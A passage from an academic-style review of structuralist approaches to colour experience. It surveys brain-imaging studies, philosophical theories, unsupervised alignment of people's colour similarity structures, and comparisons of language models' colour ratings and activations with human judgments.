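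In a further test, they left one colour out of the training and checked whether a different program, based on a model of how cells respond to hue, could still identify it. Its accuracy fell from 81 to 45 per cent for V1 but hardly changed for V4. The V4 response to orange seems to lie between those to red and yellow, so the program could identify orange without being trained on it, much as Hume's man could imagine the missing shade of blue.

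Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the basis of colour experience, and that V1 probably processes colour at an earlier stage. The evidence for the circle is fairly good. Eight colours can be arranged in a ring in 2,520 ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, so an area's responses would rarely match the correct order by chance. Brouwer and Heeger also repeated the finding in 2013 with a different colour space.

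However, the result depends on the choice of dimensions. Some other pairs of dimensions in V1 also put many of the colours next to the right neighbours, but they accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in its responses, compared with about 11 per cent for the main pair. Brouwer and Heeger had reason to disregard these pairs, since the program could hardly identify colours from them. Still, the rest of the brain might use only a small part of the variation in an area. MT+, which responds mainly to motion, also scored fairly high for the order of its colours, but only because its average responses to all eight colours were nearly the same.

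The ranking of the areas by accuracy may also depend on the method. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* used optical images of monkeys' brains, and a program identified eight hues more accurately from V4 than from V1. V4 might then have both the more distinct responses and the better order. This wouldn't count against V4 as a candidate, but it would remove the contrast between distinctness and order that makes the human study such a good illustration.

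### A theory and a method

Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, developed the joint proposal into a theory of what experiences are. *Neurophenomenal structuralism* rests on two assumptions:

1. An experience's place in a quality space fully determines which experience it is.
2. The structure of the quality space mirrors a structure in the brain.

To support the second assumption, Lyre appeals to self-organising maps in the brain, whose structure he takes to correspond to that of the quality space. He accepts the ontological claim and describes his view as physicalist and reductionist. Like Loorits's account, it rules out exchanged colours.

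Lyre begins with the sense organs. Light stops at the eye, where it changes a receptor and so triggers a train of electrical impulses. Sounds and smells also trigger impulses through their receptors. Lyre infers that only relations reach the brain, such as differences in how often or when cells fire. Like Helmholtz's theory of signs, this argument is about what the brain can learn of the outside world. It doesn't show that experiences have no quality apart from their relations. A thermometer registers only relative warmth, but its mercury still has a colour and a weight. Lyre therefore needs other grounds for his first assumption.

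Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, defends the structuralist method without requiring the structuralist theory. Researchers usually look for the basis of consciousness by comparing things people see with things they don't, for example by showing a picture and quickly hiding it with another. They then have to decide whether a person really saw nothing or only failed to report it. Kob thinks researchers can avoid this problem by using only stimuli that people plainly see and asking which brain responses have the same structure as the experiences. They need only assume that relations are enough to pick out an experience, as an address is enough to pick out a house.

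Researchers often use *representational similarity analysis* to compare the structure of experience with that of brain activity. Suppose a woman rates red and orange as 1 apart, orange and green as 3, and red and green as 4. In one area of her brain, the responses to the two colors in each pair differ by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and in another by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The order of the pairs matches her ratings in the first area and is reversed in the second. The pattern of distances among a system's responses is called its *representational geometry*. A researcher can compare it with the ratings without deciding how many dimensions either has.

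Newman's objection doesn't make such comparisons trivial, because researchers specify both relations, judged similarity and distance between patterns of activity. But Kob acknowledges that there are many ways to measure that distance. A researcher who tried enough of them might find a match in almost any brain area, so she should choose her measure before looking at the results.

It is also unclear whether the brain uses these distances. Kob cites experiments by Cohen and colleagues, who asked people to spot one kind of picture among pictures of another kind. People found it harder to spot cars among houses than faces among houses, and the similarity of the brain's responses to the two kinds helped to explain such differences. In another study, the geometry in a person's own brain explained the parts of their behaviour that other people did not share. Both results suggest that the distances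 matter, but they are correlations, so an earlier stage of processing could have produced the geometry and the behaviour separately.

Kleiner asks what metaphysics this line of research presupposes, whether structure-preserving mappings are viable, and what a structure of experience is. Kob's defence answers much of the first question. A scientist who believes that red has an intrinsic quality can use V4's circle as evidence, provided she thinks that qualities and brain states vary together. She needs a reason to expect them to, and Lyre's theory provides one, since he holds that experience is nothing more than a structure the brain also has.

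On the second question, Fink and colleagues expect a *homomorphism* from brain states to experiences, which may be many-to-one, rather than an isomorphism, because several brain states may go with a single experience. For example, a man may see the same red after some of his neurons have died. By their definition, if some brain states stand in a relation, the experiences that go with them must stand in the corresponding relation.

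This condition requires similarity relations among brain responses to carry over to experiences, when it should require the reverse. If no response in an area were more like one response than another, there would be no such relations to carry over, and the area would pass automatically. The condition may also rule out a good candidate. Suppose that a woman's brain can produce the same experience of orange in two ways, and that its response to red is slightly more like the first than the second. Both responses to orange produce the same experience, so red can't look more like one than the other, and the relation doesn't carry over.

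Fink and colleagues seem to want the converse, that if one colour looks more like a second than like a third, the responses must be related in the same way. This excludes the area without relations and allows differences in the brain that don't show up in experience. Even this is probably too strict, because brain responses and people's judgments vary from one occasion to the next. Kob says that an exact mapping is often not feasible and that similarity of structure comes in degrees. The constraint can then be used to rank areas, as it ranks V4 above V1, but nobody has established how close a match has to be.

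Kleiner's third question affects the experience side of the comparison. Brouwer and Heeger took the similarities between colours from a standard colour space and did not ask their five participants to judge them. Fink and colleagues recommend working out each person's own quality space before combining results from different people. They admit that different tests produce slightly different spaces, so a brain area whose activity matches one space may not match another. For experiences with very little structure, such as hunger and fullness, almost any area might match.

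### Changing one colour changes them all

If each quality is what it is because of its relations to all the others, changing one part of a quality space changes the rest. Fink and colleagues call this *phenomenal holism*. They conclude that people who cannot distinguish red from green experience every colour, including blue and yellow, differently from other people. On this view, someone who had only ever experienced one colour could not know which colour it was, or even that it was a colour.

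Holism also changes what scientists should look for. If Fink and colleagues are right, no brain state is sufficient by itself for a particular shade of red, because the same state in a brain with a different range of responses would go with a different experience. Researchers would first have to find the system that produces the whole colour space, and then the state within it that corresponds to the shade. On this view, responses the brain isn't having now can still affect how a tomato looks, because the brain's present wiring determines which responses are possible.

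When the people in the laser experiment saw their new blue-green, each of their other colours gained a relation to it. The simplest form of holism implies that tomatoes and lemons looked different to them from then on, which is harder to accept. A structuralist can reply that the space consists of possible experiences, so the new blue-green was already part of it before they saw it.

This reply doesn't help if the range of possible experiences changes. Suppose doctors gave a colour-blind man the missing kind of cone, and his brain learned to use it. He could now distinguish red from green, but it isn't obvious that the sky would have to look different too. If he said the sky looked just as before, a strict holist would have to say he was mistaken. A moderate holist could say the blue had changed only slightly, because its distances from yellow, white and black were still the same.

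Philosophers have made a similar complaint about holism in the theory of meaning. If the meaning of a word depends on all the speaker's other words, two people with slightly different vocabularies never mean the same thing by any word. Fink and colleagues answer that this is no objection to holism about experience, because people must share meanings to talk but need not share experiences. They expect experiences to vary, since eyes and brains do. Kob adds that the method needs only a weaker holism, which lets researchers identify experiences by their relations without saying what makes them what they are. This weaker version avoids the difficulty about the sky but gives up the claim that the colour-blind man's blue must differ from other people's.

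### How the rest of the brain uses the pattern

A brain area's activity could match the structure of the colours perfectly and still have nothing to do with experiencing them, since activity just before or after the true basis might have the same structure. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, therefore argue that a match is not enough. Researchers can find out how alike two colours look to somebody only from what she says or does. If the structure that mirrors her experience had no effect on her reports, quality spaces based on those reports would be no guide to it. Paßler and Doerig conclude that the structure must shape her reports in a way that preserves the similarities, and they set out four criteria.

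The first is *sensitivity*, which means that changes in the structure must make some difference to later processing. The physical position of neurons fails this test. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex tend to respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, and Fink and colleagues cite this layout as evidence that neural structure mirrors experience. But moving a cell while keeping all its connections would make no difference to later processing. Structuralists should therefore look at which cells are connected and how they respond, not where they are.

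*Organisation* requires that small changes in the structure have small effects and large changes have large ones. A lantern that shone more brightly for a larger army would meet this requirement, but Paul Revere's signal, one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea, did not. Paßler and Doerig use this criterion against integrated information theory, which ties experience to everything a system's parts could do to one another, including what currently silent neurons could do. Disabling a silent neuron changes this structure without changing what the person reports. A defender of the theory could reply that the person's experience did change, and that reports can be reliable in ordinary life without reflecting every such intervention. Paßler and Doerig assume only that reports match experience under standard conditions.

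The *exploitation* criterion requires later stages to use the similarities. Suppose that the responses to red and orange in V4 overlap, but the next stage passes on only the strongest signal. Later stages would then receive one signal for red, another for orange and a third for blue, with orange no closer to red than to blue. V4 would have the right geometry, but that geometry could not explain why people say that orange looks like red. Researchers have proposed a process of this kind for colour. Kob argues that no part of the brain has to read the whole geometry, because similar activity will tend to have similar effects further on. This is plausible in general, but similar activity would not have similar effects if only the strongest signal got through.

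*Contextualisation*, the last criterion, is the most important for structuralism. In a simple model, colour has two dimensions, red–green and yellow–blue. Emotion can also have two, unpleasant to pleasant and calm to excited. Two groups of neurons could have the same geometry while one was involved in seeing and the other in feeling. The geometry alone would not show which was which. Paßler and Doerig think that the difference lies in the *computational context*, meaning where the signals come from and what later processes do with them. Swapping all the connections of the two groups would also swap their roles.

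A structuralist can accept most of this. The context consists of causal relations between the group of neurons and the rest of the brain, so he can count it as more structure. Colour and emotion might also have different geometries once lightness and the other asymmetries of colour are included. But if he counts the context, a place in colour space no longer determines an experience by itself, and Lyre's first assumption has to refer to a much larger structure. V4 would then be at most part of the basis of colour experience, even if its activity matched the colour circle closely.

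Paßler and Doerig base their account of experience on use, so they have to specify which uses count. A firefly's flash means a mate to another firefly and a meal to a predator, so one signal can have different contents for different users. Several systems in the brain may likewise use the same response in V4, one to name a colour and another to guide the hand towards a fruit. Yet the person seems to have only one experience of orange.

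### Why the structure comes with experience

Even a perfect match in the right context would not explain why the activity comes with any experience. A digital camera represents colours by numbers, and similar colours can get similar numbers, but few people think the camera sees anything. Lyre says his theory is about the specific content of conscious states, not when a state is conscious.

Kob describes two ways structure and consciousness might be connected. On some theories, becoming conscious of a colour changes activity in the sensory areas themselves, for example because signals begin to flow back from later stages to earlier ones. The right geometry might then occur only when a person is conscious of what she sees. On other theories, the same geometry can occur without consciousness, as Rosenthal thinks it does when an unseen disc speeds up a response. Something else would then have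 to make the state conscious, such as the spread of its information throughout the brain.

Kob finds it more plausible that conscious processing has a geometry of its own. He points to people with *blindsight*, who respond to things they say they cannot see. Their performance across many tests differs from that of people with normal sight. This is weak evidence, since the damage to their brains could explain the difference. A better test would measure how healthy people's brains respond to colours they do not consciously see, but such signals are hard to obtain. Even a distinct geometry would not show that the sensory areas are sufficient, because, as Kob notes, later stages can alter the activity in earlier ones.

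If V4's circle appeared only when people consciously saw the colours, researchers would have a much better correlate of colour experience. Someone who thinks that experience has content beyond its structure would still ask why that content accompanies the circle. But if experience is nothing but structure, and the camera's numbers can have the same geometry as the brain's responses, Lyre needs to say what further structure makes only the brain's responses an experience.

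## Comparing people's colour experience by structure, 2021 to the present

Finding the brain activity that goes with Anna's experience of red would leave open whether Ben's experience of red is like hers. Researchers who compare two people's similarity ratings normally start by pairing Anna's experience of a red chip with Ben's experience of the same chip. This assumes that the two experiences correspond, which is part of what Locke wanted to know. Since 2021, a group of researchers, mostly in Japan and Australia, has tried to work out the pairing from the ratings alone.

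### Describing an experience by all its relations

Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, proposed characterising an experience by its relations to all other experiences, because describing one by itself is so hard. They took the idea from category theory, a branch of mathematics. A *category* consists of objects with arrows between them. Every object has an arrow to itself, and arrows combine, so if there are arrows from A to B and from B to C, there is also one from A to C.

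In their simplest example, the objects are a person's experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine. An arrow joins any two whose colours she finds nearly indistinguishable. The *Yoneda lemma* implies that two objects in a category are equivalent exactly when they have the same relations to everything in it. In this example, "equivalent" means nearly indistinguishable. The less obvious half of the proof is that if the sunset and the crayon are nearly indistinguishable from exactly the same things, the crayon must be nearly indistinguishable from the sunset, because the sunset is nearly indistinguishable from itself.

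Tsuchiya and Saigo admit that the lemma gives no surprising results in a category this simple. Their example also isn't quite a category, because its arrows don't always combine when small differences add up, as with Goodman's greys. They suggest replacing the arrows with degrees of similarity, which would avoid this problem.

A bigger limitation is that the proof needs a direct relation between the sunset and the crayon. One person can compare red at the centre of her visual field with red at the edge, which is one of the uses Tsuchiya and Saigo have in mind. But nobody can compare Anna's red directly with Ben's, so there are no arrows between them and the lemma doesn't apply.

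To compare two people, Tsuchiya and Saigo use *functors*, which are mappings from one category to another that preserve the arrows. They imagine that Ms X finds the three reds nearly indistinguishable while Mr Y can tell them all apart. His experiences have no arrows between them to preserve, so each can map to any of hers, which gives 27 functors. In the other direction there are only three, because all her experiences have to map to the same one of his. A functor can therefore exist between two people who see things quite differently, so a useful comparison needs a stricter standard.

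Tsuchiya and Saigo also answer a critic who imagined an unfamiliar creature called Karl. If we know only that Karl's first experience is more like his second than his third, we can't tell whether he is experiencing reds, greens or smells. They reply that a large collection of relations would settle which. They point out that doctors have not reported a patient who lost red but kept the other colours, whereas people often forget a single concept.

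More relations would help, because they remove symmetries and so narrow down which of Karl's experiences could correspond to which of ours. But however long the list of relations gets, the critic can still ask about the quality of the corresponding experiences. The medical evidence suggests that the brain processes colours together, but someone who thinks each colour has its own content can accept that too.

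### Matching two sets of distances

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used a stricter method, *unsupervised alignment*. A program matches two similarity structures using only the distances within each, without labels for which items correspond.

Let Dᵢⱼ be the dissimilarity between colours i and j for Anna, and D′ₖₗ the dissimilarity between colours k and l for Ben. A matching Γ is a table of weights, where Γᵢₖ is the share of the total that goes from Anna's colour i to Ben's colour k. The weights add up to 1 and every colour has an equal share. *Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport* looks for the matching with the lowest value of

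Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. If i goes to k and j goes to l, the distance between i and j should be close to the distance between k and l. The formula adds a cost whenever they differ.

For example, suppose that for both Anna and Ben, colours 1 and 2 are 1 apart, colours 2 and 3 are 2 apart, and colours 1 and 3 are 3 apart. In a one-to-one matching each weight is 1/3, so the formula multiplies every squared difference by 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Matching each colour with itself gives a total of 0. Swapping colours 1 and 3 pairs Anna's distance of 1 with Ben's distance of 2, and her 2 with his 1. Each pair has a squared difference of 1, and the formula counts both pairs twice, once in each order, so the total is 4/9.

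The table gives the cost of all six one-to-one matchings. The last column gives the costs if colours 2 and 3 are also 1 apart, so the end colours are 2 apart.

| Anna's colours 1, 2 and 3 go to Ben's | Cost with distances 1, 2 and 3 | Cost with distances 1, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4/9 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 16/9 | 4/9 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12/9 | 4/9 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12/9 | 4/9 |

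With equal steps, the structure has a symmetry, so two matchings cost nothing and the program has no reason to prefer either.

Suppose that, in the structure without a symmetry, colours 1 and 3 are swapped for Ben but not for Anna. Ben rates the distance between colours 1 and 2 as 2, and the distance between colours 2 and 3 as 1. A researcher who pairs the colours by their labels finds a correlation of 0.5 between Ben's ratings and Anna's, and learns only that they partly disagree. The alignment program matches Anna's colour 1 to Ben's colour 3, with a perfect fit.

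Two sets of three colours can be matched one-to-one in six ways, but for two sets of 93 colours the number of ways has 145 digits. The program can't try them all, so it starts with a random matching and improves it. It can get stuck at a matching that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the best-scoring matching.

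### Ninety-three colours

They recruited people online and kept the data of 426 with typical colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, mostly red-green. They excluded people who answered inattentively and people who said they were colour-blind but whose results on a number-reading test didn't fit. In each trial, two coloured discs appeared on a grey background for a quarter of a second, and the participant rated how alike they were on an eight-point scale.

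A set of 93 colours makes 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself, which is too many to rate in one sitting. People with typical colour vision each rated up to 162 pairs, and colour-blind people up to 81. Everyone rated their pairs twice so that the researchers could check for consistency.

Kawakita and colleagues therefore pooled 75 ratings from each of 128 people to give each group 9,600 ratings, or about two for each pair of colours. A program then positioned the 93 colours as points whose distances fitted the group's ratings. They aligned the points from two groups with no members in common, and repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups. They used the identities of the colours only afterwards, to check how often the program had matched a colour with itself.

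| Groups compared | Same colour was the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colour-typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Both colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The program nearly always matched a colour with itself or came close when it compared two colour-typical groups or two colour-blind groups. It did little better than chance when it compared a colour-typical group with a colour-blind one, although their ratings still agreed fairly well when the researchers paired the colours by label. In one example, the distances between colours correlated at 0.66 for a colour-typical and a colour-blind group, compared with 0.88 for two colour-typical groups. Kawakita and colleagues think the alignment probably failed because reds and greens were close together for the colour-blind groups.

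This is plausible, but the two groups also did slightly different tasks. The discs appeared in different positions, and the colour-blind participants used a scale from −4 to 4 without a zero, while the others used 0 to 7. The comparison would be worth repeating with the same task for everyone.

The low matching rate shows that colour-blind people's colour structure differs from other people's, but not that they experience every colour differently, as Fink, Kob and Lyre think they do. A small difference in structure can upset the whole matching. If Anna's three colours are 1, 1.1 and 2.1 apart and Ben's are 1.1, 1 and 2.1 apart, the best matching swaps the end colours. Only one colour in three is then matched to itself, although no distance differs by more than 0.1.

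### What pooling hides

Kawakita and colleagues compared groups, not individuals, although the paper's title refers to "my red" and "your red". Two large random samples from one population will usually have similar averages even if the individuals vary widely. In 2015, for example, some people saw a striped dress in a photograph as blue and black, and others saw it as white and gold. The neuroscientist Andreas Bartels explained in Smithsonian Magazine's *Do we see the same colors as others?* that people's brains sometimes make different calculations about the lighting. If half of each group had seen the dress each way, the two groups' pooled ratings would have matched very well, even though many pairs of individuals would have disagreed.

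The 20 comparisons are also not fully independent. Each comparison between colour-blind groups split 256 of the 257 colour-blind participants into two groups of 128, so these comparisons all used almost the same people.

The high matching rates show that a group's average structure is distinctive enough for a program to match colours without labels. It is not known whether the same is true of one person's structure. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that testing this would require more than 4,000 ratings from each individual, which they plan to collect. They may well find differences, as Zimnicki and Rogers did between individual colour spaces. In its press release on the alignment study, the University of Tokyo (2025) called the question of whether we see colours the same way "impossible to answer at present".

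### Children and adults

In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task* (2025), Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues compared the colour structures of young children and adults. Young children may not be able to describe what they see, so the task didn't rely on verbal descriptions. Participants rated the similarity of pairs from a set of nine colours on a four-point scale. The researchers concluded that children's colour structures are similar to those of adults, with subtle changes during childhood in colour categories and in the distinction between warm and cool colours.

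In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) reanalysed the data and argued that the changes with age could be due to careless answers. They simulated each child by taking an adult's ratings and adding errors. A simulated three-year-old answered at random for 20 per cent of the pairs of different colours, and a twelve-year-old for 5 per cent. They also added some variation to every rating. The simulated children showed the same changes as the real ones.

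Because the scale has ends, random answers can make the average rating change with age even if the colours look the same to children of every age. Suppose every child sees red and blue in a way that calls for a rating of 1, the lowest. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 4 average 2.5, so three-year-olds who answer at random a fifth of the time average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. Twelve-year-olds answer at random less often, so their average is lower, at about 1.08.

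The simulation removes the evidence that children's colour experience changes, but it doesn't prove that it stays the same. The conclusion that children and adults have broadly similar structures still holds, because noise would make the structures look less alike. However, the correlation between each child's ratings and the adult average is calculated by pairing colours by label, which presupposes the correspondence that the alignment method was designed to test.

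Bosten and Franklin also doubt that similarity ratings reveal anything specific about qualia. They point out that models of basic visual signals already account well for such ratings, and that a change at any stage from the cones onwards could affect the ratings. This is a good reason not to treat a rating as a direct measurement of experience, but it doesn't show that ratings are unrelated to experience, since early signals presumably help determine both how colours look and what people say about them.

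### Predicting colours from other people's brains

Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, compared people's brain activity instead of their ratings. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, 15 people looked at shades of red, green and yellow. The researchers aimed to predict which colour a person was seeing, using a program trained only on other people's brain activity.

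Brains differ in shape, so the researchers first translated everyone's brain activity into a common format, using each person's responses to colourless patterns shown at known places in the visual field. They then trained the program on the colour responses of all but one person and tested it on that person. It succeeded in visual areas V1, V2, V3, V4 and LO1.

The predictions seem to depend partly on location. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* reports that each colour has its own spatial map of the visual field in each brain area, and that these maps are consistent across people. So the program may recognise red partly by where in the visual field the response is strongest, and not by how similar that response is to the response to yellow. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people share the structure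 of similarities that Lyre's theory requires.

It is more relevant to the physiological argument about exchanged colours. On Nida-Rümelin's model, a tomato should produce the same signals in a pseudonormal man as something greenish does in other people. If the differences between the maps depend on those signals, a program trained on other people might classify the tomato as green from his brain responses. That would be striking evidence that his brain responds differently, even though he names colours normally. To conclude that the tomato also *looks* green to him, we would still have to assume that people whose brains respond alike have similar experiences. Bartels told Science News that the findings can't show how it feels to see red.

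### Would inverted colours pass the test?

Palmer's isomorphism constraint applies to this method too. If Ben's colours were inverted relative to Anna's in a way that preserved every similarity, the program would report a perfect match, just as it would if their experiences were the same.

Kawakita and colleagues accept that a structural match is necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not sufficient evidence that they do. They warn against inferring more by pointing out that a language model's colour similarities can also be aligned with people's, and they don't conclude that the model has experiences.

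Their method can detect an exchange of colours only if it disturbs some similarities. If only blue and yellow were swapped for the man in Locke's example, the program could match his blue to other people's yellow. The results also suggest that the 93 colours have no near-perfect symmetry, since otherwise the program would often have produced a reversed matching. But this asymmetry might come from the selection of colours, for example if it included more reds than greens. Even if colour space is asymmetrical, Ben's experiences might still have unfamiliar qualities arranged in the usual way.

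In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen criticises the hypothesis that people whose colour experiences share the same overall structure have identical experiences. He quotes the *New Scientist*, which called the research "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same experiences of colour. His criticism applies to the magazine's report but not to the paper, which rejects the inference from shared structure to identical experience. He also argues that if red looks different to two people, every other colour may look different too while the structure stays the same, as an undetectable inversion requires.

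Kawakita and colleagues also conjecture that if two people's structures don't match, their experiences must differ. This is reasonable for the structures of the experiences themselves, but less so for structures based on ratings, because two people with the same experiences might rate them differently if one pays more attention to lightness. The researchers acknowledge that ratings may reflect concepts as well as experience, so a mismatch is evidence of a difference in experience, not proof.

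### From comparisons to the inside of an experience

Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed *integrated information theory* from properties they think every experience has, such as being unified and having parts. They translate these properties into requirements on a physical system. They identify the quality of an experience with a structure of causes and effects within that system, and measure the amount of consciousness by a number called Φ.

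Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, defend the theory's claim that "all quality is structure". They mean a structure within the experience of red, which the experience has regardless of its relations to other experiences. People describe a different structure when they compare red with orange. This internal structure counts as content under philosophers' usual contrast between content and structure, although it consists of relations among parts. Loorits gave a similar account of red, but based it on unconscious associations.

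Hendren and colleagues think that introspection partly reveals the internal structure of some experiences, such as the extended space in which we see things, but not of red, which just seems red all through. They therefore propose using similarity judgments as a guide. Researchers would collect these judgments, identify the neurons that support colour experience, and calculate the causal structure that goes with each colour. They would then compare these structures, looking for a common pattern that makes red closer to orange than to blue. Nobody can do this yet, because the relevant neurons are not known well enough and the calculation is very demanding.

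There are usually several ways to compare two complicated structures. Hendren and colleagues note that one might line up two colours' structures by brightness or saturation instead of hue, and they would choose the comparison that reproduces people's judgments. But if researchers choose a comparison because it matches those judgments, the match is not evidence for the theory. To test the theory, they would need to choose the comparison using some colours and then check whether it predicts judgments about others.

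Judgments may also miss part of the internal structure. Suppose one colour experience has the part a, a second has a and b, and a third has a, b, c and d. If the dissimilarity of two experiences is the number of parts that only one of them has, the distance is 1 between the first and second, 2 between the second and third, and 3 between the first and third. Adding a part z to all three leaves every distance the same, so no comparison among these colours could reveal z.

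If all colour experiences share a part, z, that sounds lack, comparing colours with sounds might reveal it. Kawakita and colleagues also recommend comparisons between the senses, because they think that more relations characterise an experience more uniquely. But comparisons could not reveal a part that belonged to every experience, however many judgments people made.

Hendren and colleagues also claim that their theory answers Newman's objection, because each quality has an internal structure that makes it what it is. But Newman's theorem applies to the parts of an experience too, so their answer works only if they specify the relation between those parts as cause and effect, as their theory does. Similarity judgments can't establish that this is the right relation, because people who compare red with orange don't report any causes inside either experience.

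## Comparing artificial systems with human experience, 2021 to the present

A *language model* is a computer program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. Researchers can ask it for numerical ratings of how alike pairs of colours are, then compare its ratings with people's. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this method for studying how the models represent things, since psychologists have long used it to study people.

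Researchers can also look inside some models. A model converts each word into a list of numbers, called *activations*, and changes the list in stages, or *layers*. The distances between a layer's activations for different colours make up that layer's representational geometry. A model's ratings need not match its geometry, just as a clerk can look up the distance between two towns in a table that lists them alphabetically rather than by location. A program that only processes images has a geometry but doesn't produce ratings.

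Suppose that the ratings or the geometry match the structure of human colour experience. To conclude that the system's experience of red is like a person's, one would have to establish most of the following:

1. The system's similarity judgments agree with people's.
2. The geometry of its activations agrees with them too.
3. That geometry plays the same role in the system as the corresponding structure plays in a person.
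4. The system has experiences.
5. The structure of those experiences determines which experiences they are.

### Ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. The researchers used the 93 colours and the human ratings from their study of whether people's colour structures match. The models received each colour as a *hex code*, six characters that give the amounts of red, green and blue light (FF0000 is pure red). Each model rated how different the two colours in every pair were, from 0 to 7, and went through the whole set five times.

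The researchers averaged each model's ratings and aligned them, again without labels, with the average ratings of the colour-typical and the colour-blind people. For comparison, they included the distances in two standard colour spaces. RGB uses only the amounts of red, green and blue light, while CIELAB is meant to reflect how different colours look from one another. The table shows how well each structure fitted that of the colour-typical people. Random matching would pair one colour in 93 correctly on average.

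| Compared with colour-typical people | Correlation, colours paired by label | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 (91.4%) |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 (4.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 (11.8%) |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 (5.4%) |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |

GPT-4 correlates only slightly better than CIELAB, but their matching rates are very different. Counting only GPT-3.5's 11 matches understates how well it did, because the program usually paired a colour with a similar one when it missed. CIELAB's errors had no such pattern. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that the models' ratings are not simply distances in one of the two colour spaces. When they compared GPT-4 with the colour-blind people, the program matched one colour, the number expected by chance.

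GPT-4's matching rate is also much higher than the 51 per cent that the same researchers found between two groups of colour-typical people. The higher rate doesn't mean that GPT-4's colour structure is more human than people's, because the comparison between people used much smaller groups, while the comparison with GPT-4 used the average of everyone's ratings, which contains much less noise.

It is unclear why GPT-4 did so much better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text, but it also differed in size and the amount of training data. It matched people slightly better when the researchers gave it colour codes than when they gave it patches of colour, so it didn't need to receive an image to produce human-like ratings. It may still have learned something about colour from images during training.

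The simplest explanation of the match is that GPT-4 learned from what people have written about colours. Paint catalogues group similar shades, and guides for web designers list hex codes beside colour names. The instructions also began by saying that people had described the colours, which could have led GPT-4 to predict what people would say. Learning from human writing would also explain why GPT-4 matched people with typical colour vision and not colour-blind people, since people with typical vision presumably wrote most of the text.

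Other experiments suggest that words can convey much of this structure, though not all of it. In Simkova (2025), *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, 63 people judged the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes and, separately, of 100 captions for them. The two sets of judgments largely agreed. In Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, 16 people arranged 72 images of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of these by how similar the materials looked, then described each image in words.

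The average arrangement correlated at 0.74 with a structure that a language model derived from the descriptions. For individuals, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.53, and unsupervised alignment showed that the two structures differed at the level of single images, especially the blends. Liao and colleagues conclude that descriptions capture materials coarsely but may miss visual nuances. So even if people can communicate only structure, their ordinary descriptions leave some of it out. Hex codes may have helped GPT-4 because each code specifies an exact shade.

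### Inside models that learn only from text

Kawakita and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4's internal geometry was also human-like, because outside researchers did not have access to its activations. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had already studied the geometry of three smaller models trained only on text in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021).

The researchers started with 330 colour chips that 51 people had named. For each of the 18 most common colour words, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips given that name. They then put the words into simple sentences about objects such as skirts and fans, recorded the models' activations, and compared the distances between the activations for different words with the distances between the corresponding colours.

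In these sentences, the best layer of the language model BERT scored 0.24 on Kendall's *tau*, which is the proportion of comparisons that have the same order in both structures minus the proportion that have opposite orders. Ignoring ties, this means that if one pair of colours is farther apart than another in CIELAB, the corresponding pair of words is also farther apart in BERT about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The agreement disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, which suggests it is real, but it is far from an isomorphism.

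Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Counting which words occur near each colour word gave a score of up to 0.17, and fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23. So a model can acquire some of the structure of colour from patterns of word use alone. These patterns can also distort that structure. Words that often appear in set phrases, as "red" does in "Red Army", fitted the colour space less well.

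Abdou and colleagues also mention studies which found that people blind from birth understand the similarities between colours strikingly well. Schlick's blind man with the double cone is therefore plausible, since even a human being can judge how similar colours are in the usual way without having seen them.

Larger versions of BERT fitted CIELAB better than smaller ones, but later evidence gives little support to the suggestion that still larger models might come close to the human structure. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined six models from 2023 and 2024, each with billions of parameters, using descriptions in several languages, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". Five of the models had been trained only on text.

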